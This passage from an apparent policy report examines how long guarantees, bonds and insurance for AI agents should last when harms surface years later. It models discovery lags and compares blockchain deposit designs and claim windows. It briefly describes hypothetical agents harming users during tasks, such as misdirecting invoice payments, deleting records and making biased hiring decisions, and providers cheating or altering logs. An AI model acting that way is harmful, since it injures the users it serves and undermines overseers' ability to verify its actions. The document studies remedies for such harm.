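The 2030 discovery policy pays for all three years of theft, although the clerk had stopped stealing before the policy began, while the 2029 discovery policy pays nothing because the employer was 19 days late. The loss-sustained form works like an occurrence policy with a one-year deadline, and the discovery form works like a claims-made policy with no retroactive date.

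An employer that renews every year may do better under the loss-sustained form, which covers some losses from earlier policy periods, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2018). But according to Rough Notes, insurers treat years of theft by the same person as one occurrence and do not add the limits together. Three annual policies with $50,000 limits would not provide $150,000 for the clerk's thefts.

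Courts have enforced the deadlines strictly. An employee of Wescott Electric stole several million dollars between 2003 and 2013, while the company held four consecutive policies. Only the first two allowed an extra year for discovery. *No Coverage Available Under Crime Policy for Losses Not Discovered*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that a federal court denied coverage for losses found after the policy period and counted the ten years of theft as one occurrence. *Notice and Discovery Provisions of Commercial Crime Policy Strictly Enforced* (2008) describes an earlier Maryland case, in which a property settlement company's policy ended in September 2003 and allowed one more year for discovery. The company reported an employee's crime several years after that, and the court held that the insurer owed nothing.

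A short deadline is less harsh for an employer than it would be for an agent's customers. The employer is both the policyholder and the victim, and it can audit its own accounts before the extra year ends. In the invoicing case, the victim was the bookkeeping firm's customer, not the policyholder.

### The extra year for pension plans

American law requires anyone who handles a pension plan's money to have a bond for at least 10% of the amount handled, with a minimum of $1,000, as Doyle (2008) explains in *Guidance Regarding ERISA Fidelity Bonding Requirements*. Under eCFR's *Term of the bond, discovery period, other bond clauses*, the plan must have at least one year after the bond ends to discover a loss. A discovery-form bond can instead give the plan the right to buy that year, if the plan has already told the surety that it wants the year.

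This is twice the compulsory tail for fuel tanks, but it helps only plans that have a bond. The ERISA Advisory Council (2018) cites an informal Labor Department survey in which about a third of small plans lacked a required bond.

The 10% formula would be easy to apply to agents. An agent that paid $3 million of invoices a year would need a $300,000 bond, enough for the $270,000 loss in the invoicing case. However, these bonds cover fraud and dishonesty, and the invoicing agent may have made a mistake. The customer also took more than two years to find the loss.

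### Four designs for an agent's deposit

Some researchers want each agent's owner or backer to put up a deposit, which they would lose if the agent misbehaved. Most of these researchers would keep the money in a smart contract, a program that pays out funds under fixed rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, so neither side can take the money back on its own.

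*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) describes an early design. Three more followed in 2026: the Agentic Risk Standard, in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues); Recourse, in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner); and verifiable agent insurance, in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues).

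| Design | Who deposits the money | Who judges a claim | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured Agents | An insurer, and sometimes the agent too | The insurer, then an outside verifier | Each policy sets its own |
| Agentic Risk Standard | The agent's provider, with an underwriter behind it | An evaluator | Each agreement sets its own |
| Recourse | The operator or a surety | Arbitrators, if the evidence is incomplete or someone objects | Each contract sets its own |
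| Verifiable agent insurance | The agent's provider | An independent verifier | 30 days |

Hu and Chen's design is theoretical, with a mathematical proof but no simulation. A user who suffers a loss files a claim and posts a small bond. The insurer examines the agent's private logs and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can add a larger bond, which the insurer must match, and the verifier then decides the dispute.

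The proof requires the insurer's deposit to be at least as large as the user's loss. It also requires S + V > G, where S is the agent's own deposit, V is the value of its future business and G is what it would gain by cheating. If cheating would bring in $3,000 and future business is worth $2,500, a deposit of $1,000 is enough to deter cheating. If the agent's owner plans to close next month, V is close to zero and the deposit must exceed about $3,000.

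The model assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the user sees the loss before deciding whether to claim, so it leaves out late discovery. If the harm surfaces after the agent has recovered its deposit and closed, neither S nor V would deter the misconduct. Deterrence also does little about honest errors, because the agent's owner gains nothing from them. In those cases the deposit matters mainly as compensation.

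### Results from simulations and test networks

The Agentic Risk Standard is for jobs in which a customer hands over money before seeing the result, such as a currency exchange. An underwriter prices the risk and may ask the agent's provider for collateral, which the provider gets back if the job succeeds. *Quantifying Trust* reports a simulation of 5,000 jobs with invented failure rates. When the underwriter charged only the expected cost of claims, customers bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice that amount, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

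These results say nothing about late harms, because the simulation reveals whether each job failed as soon as it ends.

Recourse tries to repair the damage before it pays anything. If an agent deletes too many database records, the system restores a backup and the bond covers the remaining loss, up to a cap. In simulated database failures, this cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with prior approval and local repair alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rules did equally well, so the blockchain itself did not reduce losses. The blockchain's advantage is that nobody has to trust one company to hold and release the money.

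Recourse also depends on somebody challenging false claims. In the simulation, losses rose about fivefold when nobody did. Bindschaedler and colleagues have put the contracts on a public test network, but have not tried them with real customers or money at risk. They exclude leaked data and irreversible transfers, which would rule out the stolen customer database in the login example and perhaps the misdirected payments too.

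Verifiable agent insurance has come closest to real use. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and backs it with money. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools and stores a digital fingerprint of the records on the blockchain, so later changes are detectable. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to hand over the records. If it has deleted or altered them, the user wins. This handles missing logs much better than most of the older guarantees do.

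Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues ran 16 test claims on Base, a live blockchain network. Separately, in standard tests of agents, their system caught at least one violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained any (63.6%). That rose to 79.8% when they changed some of the agents' software to record details such as the user's permission in a fixed format. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations. The test claims show that the payment system works, but they don't measure how many real victims would claim in time.

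The customer in the invoicing case would discover the harm too late to claim. A user can challenge a session until 30 days after its final record or 30 days after the provider withdraws the promise, whichever comes first. If the session ended on 1 March 2027, when the agent changed the bank details, the right to claim would end on 31 March, the day of the first wrong payment and more than two years before anyone noticed.

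### How long blockchain systems hold deposits

Blockchain networks already use forfeitable deposits, known as stakes, to keep the people who run their computers honest. EigenCloud explains that delaying withdrawals stops people from removing their stakes just before a penalty. The table gives the delays in three systems. The Base figure is for a related safeguard, a period in which others can dispute a withdrawal before it becomes final.

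| System | Delay |
|---|---|
| Base | 5 days, or 1 day with two kinds of proof |
| Symbiotic, using seven-day periods | 7 to 14 days |
| EigenLayer | About 14 days |

The EigenLayer figure comes from EigenCloud's *Safety Delays*. On Symbiotic, a stake remains forfeitable until the end of the period after the owner's withdrawal request, so the delay depends on the day of the request. Symbiotic warns that if the steps needed to impose a penalty take almost as long as the delay, the owner could withdraw the stake before the penalty is imposed.

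*Stake Guarantee Window*, a post by EigenLayer's researchers, explains that half of the 14 days covers the time between a service's checks on how much stake it has. The other half gives people time to submit proof of a fault and to cancel a mistaken penalty. The calculation includes no time for discovering a fault, because it assumes that an observer "instantly submits a fraud proof".

That assumption is reasonable when the fault is a wrong calculation that another computer can repeat. It doesn't suit the flawed login page, which looks normal for four years until an attacker finds the weakness. If the developer withdrew the agent at the end of 2027, it would get its deposit back after a 14-day delay, in January 2028, about three years before the attack.

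A biased hiring decision is even harder to cover, because no simple rule identifies it. Verifiable agent insurance excludes promises that need human judgment, and *Quantifying Trust* notes that there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on biased outputs.

Commercial pressure also favours short delays. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* says the network cut its standard withdrawal period from seven days to five to free capital sooner.

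### Longer holds and pooled funds

The obvious solution is to hold deposits for longer. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) addresses providers that cheat and then leave. Under its proposal, the amount a provider can forfeit falls linearly to zero after it asks for its stake back. With a $100,000 stake and a five-year period, $60,000 would remain after two years and $20,000 after four. This may be enough to discourage cheating just before leaving, but it leaves the least money for people who discover their losses last.

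A full deposit held for ten years would protect them better. If tying up $100,000 costs the operator 5% a year, the total would be $50,000, less any interest the deposit earns. With a release test like those for coal mines, an operator could get the money back sooner if the agent's past work passed an independent check.

Pooling deposits reduces the amount each operator has to lock up, since most agents will not cause a large loss at the same time. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, puts part of each task's budget into an insurance pool. A pool can run short if a shared fault makes many agents fail together. In the Recourse simulation, a pool large enough for ten maximum claims covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen.

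*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that adding members to a pool does not solve the problem of a failure that hits every member at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared model fails and costs every member $10,000. A pool of 100 members has a 1% chance of owing $1 million, and a pool of 1,000 has the same chance of owing $10 million.

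Late claimants would also be paid last. Verifiable agent insurance pays from its reserve in the order users file, so the first users to discover a shared fault could empty it. The Johns-Manville trust had a similar problem with asbestos claims.

### Standing guarantors and named owners

A guarantor that outlives the agent could avoid locking up a separate deposit for every old task. Hu and Chen use insurers as guarantors, and Recourse allows a surety to post the bond. But both designs still require the guarantor to lock up money for as long as its promise lasts. If the guarantor only promised to pay, as sureties do for mines, the cost would be lower, but victims would depend on the guarantor staying solvent.

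Cover for AI agents could also follow the discovery form for employee theft, so that whoever insures the operator when the harm is discovered pays for its agents' earlier acts. Like claims-made cover, this works only while the operator keeps renewing. Xu and colleagues point out that the insurer would also have no history of closed claims to price from.

Once the deposit is gone, the victim needs a person or company to sue. An agent's online identity is not enough, because its owner can abandon it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can shed a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) proposes deposits as a supplement to reputation in such markets. A deposit register would be more useful to someone who discovers a loss years later if it named the agent's legal owner and that owner still had assets.

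Even a solvent owner may owe very little under its contract. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the bookkeeping firm paid $500 a month on similar terms, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $270,000 loss from its supplier.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model, would go further by limiting an agent operator's liability to its bond, provided the agent stayed within its authorised limits. The cap is meant to encourage operators to join the scheme. But if it still applied after the operator had recovered the bond, someone who discovered the harm later would have nothing to claim.

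## What the cases share and how to set a window for an agent

Insurers, regulators and legislators do not know how late the last claim will come. In the ten cases so far, they have dealt with this by choosing one event to start the period for claims and another to end it. The table compares their choices. Its figure for employee theft comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by ACFE, an association of fraud examiners. The typical fraud in the study lasted 12 months before it was detected. Testudo's AI policy is claims-made, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, and the table is based on the assumption that most other AI liability cover is too.

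| Case | What starts the clock | What stops it | Typical discovery lag | Who pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' claims-made policies | The retroactive date | The end of the policy or tail | 16 months on average, up to the claim | The doctor |
| Asbestos makers' occurrence policies | First exposure, under the continuous trigger | Only the policy limit | 20 to 50 years | The manufacturer, or a trust that pays a fraction |
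| Fuel tank policies | The retroactive date | Six months after the policy ends | No reliable figure | The owner or a state fund |
| Coal clean-up bonds | The last seeding or fertilising | Release after five or ten years, if the plants survive | Years, for acid drainage | The company, or else the public |
| PIP's certificates | The certifier's approval | Expiry or withdrawal | Up to seven and a half years | The certifier in France, nobody in Germany |
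| Small aircraft | First delivery, or the fitting of a new part | 18 years | No figure | A careless mechanic, owner or pilot, if there was one |
| Nuclear plants | The accident | 30 years for injuries, 10 for other damage | Decades, for cancers | Nobody, unless the country has arranged longer cover |
| EU product liability | Release or substantial modification | 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries | No data yet | Whoever is at fault under national law |
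| AI liability cover | The retroactive date | The end of the policy or tail | Unknown | The developer or operator |
| Employee theft ("loss sustained") | The start of the policy | At most a year after the policy ends | 12 months (median) | The employer |

The length of a guarantee often has little to do with how long the harm takes to surface. A fuel tank owner gets six months to report leaks that can go unnoticed underground for years, and Congress settled on the eighteen-year period for aircraft through a political bargain.

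### How late claims fail

In many of these cases, the right to sue lasted longer than the money to pay claims. Legislators decide how long a victim can sue, while insurers and regulators decide how long the money stays available, and usually nobody has to make the two periods match. Clients of closed English law firms and patients of doctors who didn't buy tail coverage can have valid claims against someone who can't pay. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents is the main exception, because governments agreed to provide the missing money themselves.

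Insurers have also tended to leave the market after late claims they had not priced, as malpractice insurers did in the 1970s and pollution insurers did in the 1980s. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* attributes most of the fundamental changes in American injury and insurance law over fifty years to harm that surfaces late, and suggests that new technologies could bring more such changes. Judges made most of those changes case by case, over decades. An insurer that sells ten years of cover for an agent therefore has to guess what the agent will do in the first year and what courts will decide in the tenth.

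Abraham, the insurance scholar, has argued that lawyers and insurers had too little evidence to foresee this. John Goldberg, who reviewed the argument in 2026 for the online law journal Jotwell, is less sure, because legal scholars were already discussing mass injury lawsuits in the 1950s. Insurers have begun to write AI exclusions before any large wave of claims. That protects them from selling decades of cover for risks they haven't priced, but it leaves victims with fewer policies to collect from.

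Some of the companies responsible did not last long enough to pay. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after inspectors arrived, and oil companies could sell old wells to financially weak owners. A young AI company may leave even fewer assets behind than a factory would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that smaller developers' assets are mostly software, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. In California, where many of these staff work, an employer can't stop them from joining a rival.

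Other claims failed because records had been lost. Asbestos manufacturers had to search for their own old insurance policies, and thousands of women in France could not prove which implant they had.

### What is different about agents

Developers replace agents much faster than manufacturers replaced the products in the older cases. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an agent, put it into use and learn from the results, compared with about ten years for a car. If harms take two years on average to surface, a typical harm appears three generations after the agent that caused it. By then the developer may no longer have the old version to test.

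Agents are also more likely to fail together because so many of them run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured that most developers keep a rival supplier's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model visibly stops working, but not when it has a hidden error, because nobody knows to switch.

Agents have one large advantage because their logs can record the exact minute of each act. Asbestos courts had to estimate when workers breathed the dust, and tank insurers argued about when a leak began. With a complete log, nobody would need to argue about when the invoicing agent changed the supplier's bank details, though an insurer might still dispute the date of the injury. Xu and colleagues would also use records of an agent's behaviour before any claim, to estimate the losses its insurer should expect.

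Finally, an operator can close almost as easily as it started. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, partly because they doubt that people who misuse it could pay for the damage. Requiring operators to be insured while they are running would not be enough for late harms, since many claims would arrive after they had closed.

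### A window based on assumed lags

No one has the data to say how long agents' harms stay hidden, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose an agent works for one year and makes harmful errors at a steady rate. Suppose also that these errors take an average of two years to discover and that the delays follow an exponential distribution, so an error that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing in the next month however long it has been there.

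Let m be the average lag and w the number of years that the guarantee continues after the working year. An error made s years before the end of that year has s + w years to surface, and the chance that it stays hidden for longer is e^(−(s + w)/m). Averaging this over the year, with s running from 0 to 1, gives the share of harms that surface too late:

share = m × (1 − e^(−1/m)) × e^(−w/m)

If the guarantee ends with the working year, w is 0 and the share is 2 × (1 − 0.607), or about 79%. To reduce the share to 5%, the guarantee has to continue for 2 × ln(0.787 ÷ 0.05) years, or about 5.5 years.

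The answer depends heavily on the average lag. Security flaws in software are the best-measured comparison. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined 5,914 publicly listed flaws in eleven open-source projects. The flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average, ranging from about two years in the Chromium browser to about seven in the OpenSSL encryption library. An exponential distribution fitted these lifetimes well.

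It also depends on the shape of the distribution. Half of the lags in the example are longer than 1.39 years. If that stays true but the lags follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1.5, the share of lags over six years rises from 5% to 16%. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, and sigma measures the spread of that curve. With a sigma of 1.5, many lags are very short and a few are extremely long.

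| Assumed lags | Harms still hidden when the working year ends | Extra years needed to reach 5% | Cost of holding a $1 million bond that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean of 1 year | 63% | 2.5 | $200,000 |
| Exponential, mean of 2 years | 79% | 5.5 | $440,000 |
| Exponential, mean of 4 years | 88% | 11.5 | $920,000 |
| Exponential, mean of 7 years | 93% | 20.5 | $1.64 million |
| Lognormal, median of 1.39 years, sigma of 1.5 | 77% | 15.9 | $1.27 million |

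The last column assumes that tying up money costs 8% a year, without compounding. Under the assumptions in the second and last rows, nearly the same share of harms is still hidden at the end of the working year (79% under one and 77% under the other), so an insurer with a year of data could not tell which was right. But one requires a window of five and a half years and the other almost sixteen.

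Evidence from Linux, the open-source operating system, suggests taking the longer window seriously. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, matched 125,183 bugs in the system's core with the changes that introduced them. The average lag was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7, roughly what a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1.5 would give. About 4.2% of the bugs lasted more than ten years, compared with 3.6% under that lognormal and less than 1% under an exponential distribution with the same average. Both distributions would give about 9% lasting more than five years, but the actual figure was 13.5%.

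Qu first looked only at bugs fixed in 2025 and found that 19.4% of them had lasted more than five years. The share in the full record is lower, probably in part because the record starts in 2005, so a bug fixed in 2007 could not show a long lag. Any new database of agent claims will have the same bias toward short lags.

Software bugs are an imperfect guide to when harm from an agent will surface. Both studies measure how long it took somebody to fix a flaw, which is a little longer than it took to find it, and they leave out flaws nobody has found. Many flaws never cause a loss. A wrong entry in a customer's accounts may also be harder to find than a bug in Linux, which thousands of programmers read and test.

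### The cost of waiting

Holding the whole $1 million bond for 5.5 years costs the operator about $440,000 at 8%, compared with $275,000 at the 5% used in earlier examples. In the lognormal case the cost exceeds the bond, so a full deposit makes little sense if the lags are that long.

A cheaper method is to release the bond gradually, keeping the amount held proportional to the harm still expected. If lags are exponentially distributed with an average of two years, the bond after t years would be $1 million × e^(−t/2). That leaves $368,000 after two years, $135,000 after four and $64,000 after five and a half, when the operator gets the rest back. The total cost falls to about $150,000.

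In the invoicing case, the customer makes its claim about twenty months after the end of 2027. The bond would still hold about $430,000, enough to cover the $270,000 loss. But if the sister companies had compared accounts a year later than they did, the loss would have grown to $390,000 and the bond would have shrunk to about $260,000.

When losses accumulate until somebody notices, the ones found last are often the largest. In ACFE's cases, frauds that came to light within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. If every case had cost the median for its group, that 5% would account for about 28% of the total losses. A release schedule based on the number of harms still hidden therefore returns the guarantee money too quickly. The schedule should be based on the expected cost of those harms, with a minimum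 held back that is large enough to pay one serious late claim.

The schedule is also wrong if the assumed curve is wrong. After five and a half years, a schedule based on the lognormal curve would still hold about $214,000, more than three times as much as this one.

### When the clock should start

A legislator or insurer could start the window at each act, at the release of the version that made the error, or at the end of the deployment, when the operator stops using the agent. Suppose the window is ten years. A developer releases an agent on 1 January 2027 and replaces the model at the start of 2030, and the operator stops using the agent at the end of 2032.

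| Clock starts with | Deadline for an error on 1 March 2027 | Deadline for an error on 1 December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The act | 1 March 2037 | 1 December 2039 |
| The version's release | 1 January 2037 | 1 January 2037 |
| The end of the deployment | 31 December 2042 | 31 December 2042 |

Counting the window from the version's release resembles the aircraft and EU rules. It gives the developer one date to plan around, but someone harmed in the version's last month is protected for almost three years less than someone harmed at the start. The developer can also influence the date by deciding what counts as a new version. Counting from the end of the deployment needs no detailed records and protects everyone for at least ten years, but an operator that runs an agent for twenty years would remain liable for the agent's first mistakes for thirty years.

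Counting from the act gives every victim the same amount of time. Logs make this practical for agents, as it never was for asbestos, but somebody has to keep them. If the log is missing, a court could assume that the act happened on the last day the agent was in use, which would give the operator a reason to keep it. The rule would also have to define whether a repeated error counts as one act or many. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and they suggest that AI policies should explicitly define which errors are grouped together.

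### Paying for the tail in advance

An operator that might vanish could pay for its tail cover before the agent acts. Suppose the agent's year of work will cause $10,000 of harm on average. Ignoring expenses and interest, claims-made cover for that year costs about $2,100 and the tail cover about $7,900. Given the choice, an operator will be tempted to buy only the claims-made cover, so this works only if a law or a customer requires both.

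A prepaid tail is difficult for the insurer, which must again forecast many years of claims, as malpractice insurers did before they gave up occurrence policies. The cover also depends on the insurer's ability to pay those claims, and it may leave the gap that David Halbreich described to Help Net Security if the operator is sold.

As a compromise for insurance in general, Abraham suggests selling policies that last several years, so that insurers have to think further ahead without promising cover forever. If the lags are exponential and average two years, a policy that accepted claims during the agent's working year and the two years after it would miss 29% of the harms, compared with 79% for a policy that accepted claims only during the working year. Insurers might be willing to price a three-year period.

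### Releasing money when the work passes a check

A regulator could return an agent's bond the way coal regulators do, once an independent reviewer has checked a sample of the agent's past work against outside records.

Checks like this can pay for themselves. If they halve the average lag from two years to one, the window needed to reach 5% falls from 5.5 years to 2.5, and the cost of holding the full bond falls by almost $240,000. ACFE found that active methods, such as monitoring and reconciling accounts, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than waiting for a confession or a call from the police. Some of that difference may be because monitoring catches the simpler frauds.

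The evidence from software is mixed on whether automated testing gets bugs fixed sooner. Qu found that programmers fixed 69% of the Linux bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 31% of those introduced in 2014, and attributes much of the improvement to automated testing. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of strange inputs, had not significantly reduced how long the memory flaws they are good at finding stay in the code.

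A check also finds only what the inspector looks for, as the PIP audits showed. Comparing bank details would expose the invoicing agent's error but not biased hiring decisions or a flawed login page. Returning the whole bond after an agent passes a check would therefore be risky. A regulator could release most of it and keep the rest for harms the check does not cover.

### A final cut-off with exceptions

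Developers and insurers want a date after which nobody can sue. If the lags in the example are exponentially distributed, a cut-off ten years after each act would bar 0.7% of claims, so it would harm few people but save insurers very little. If they are lognormally distributed, it would bar 9%, and insurers would save more only because those victims lose the right to claim.

Exceptions can make this fairer. One could cover concealment, as the aircraft rule does. A law for agents could presume concealment if a company deletes logs it had a duty to keep.

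The EU's exception for slow-developing injuries would miss most of the agent harms that surface late, because those harms happen early and go unnoticed. Legislators could extend the exception to any harm that a reasonable person would not have discovered, but developers would then no longer have a firm end date for their liability. A separate, longer limit for hidden financial loss, perhaps fifteen years as in English negligence law, would give victims more time to claim while still giving developers an end date.

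### Keeping logs as long as the claims

The logs should last as long as the window. The EU requires logs for high-risk AI to be kept for six months, which would be far too short for a ten-year window.

Keeping an agent's logs for ten years has its own risks, because they may contain bank details, medical questions and private messages that would attract thieves. One answer is to keep a short record of each important act and delete the rest sooner. Each record would include the time, the agent's version, what the agent changed and who had authorised it. An independent party would need to hold the records, because they might be lost if the operator closed.

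Even a perfect log doesn't preserve the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time anyone sues. Its absence may not matter much under strict liability, but a claimant who has to prove carelessness could be unable to do so without it.

### A fund for what remains

No private guarantee will last long enough to cover every harm, so someone has to decide how to handle the last 5% of harms. A fund could pay these claims from a small charge on every agent in use, like the state funds for leaking fuel tanks.

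If an agent's year of work causes $10,000 of harm on average, and its guarantee lasts 5.5 years longer, the fund should expect to pay about $500 if the lags are exponential and about $1,600 if they are lognormal, or more if late losses are larger than early ones. A fund that charged too little would discover the mistake only after many of the responsible operators had gone, and would have to collect the shortfall from newer ones.

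A flat charge also makes careful operators pay for careless ones. The fund could charge less for agents that pass regular checks, though someone would have to carry them out. Politicians can also close a fund, as Michigan's did with the state's fuel tank fund.

A shared fault in a widely used model is the most serious threat to a fund or a pool of deposits. Private insurance could cover only part of the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Weil and colleagues propose that courts award larger punitive damages to a company's early victims when the same conduct risked a disaster too large to insure. Companies would then pay for the risk while they still have money, but the damages would go to people who had already sued. Those who discovered their losses later would still need the fund, and a government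 would have to back it for losses too large to insure.
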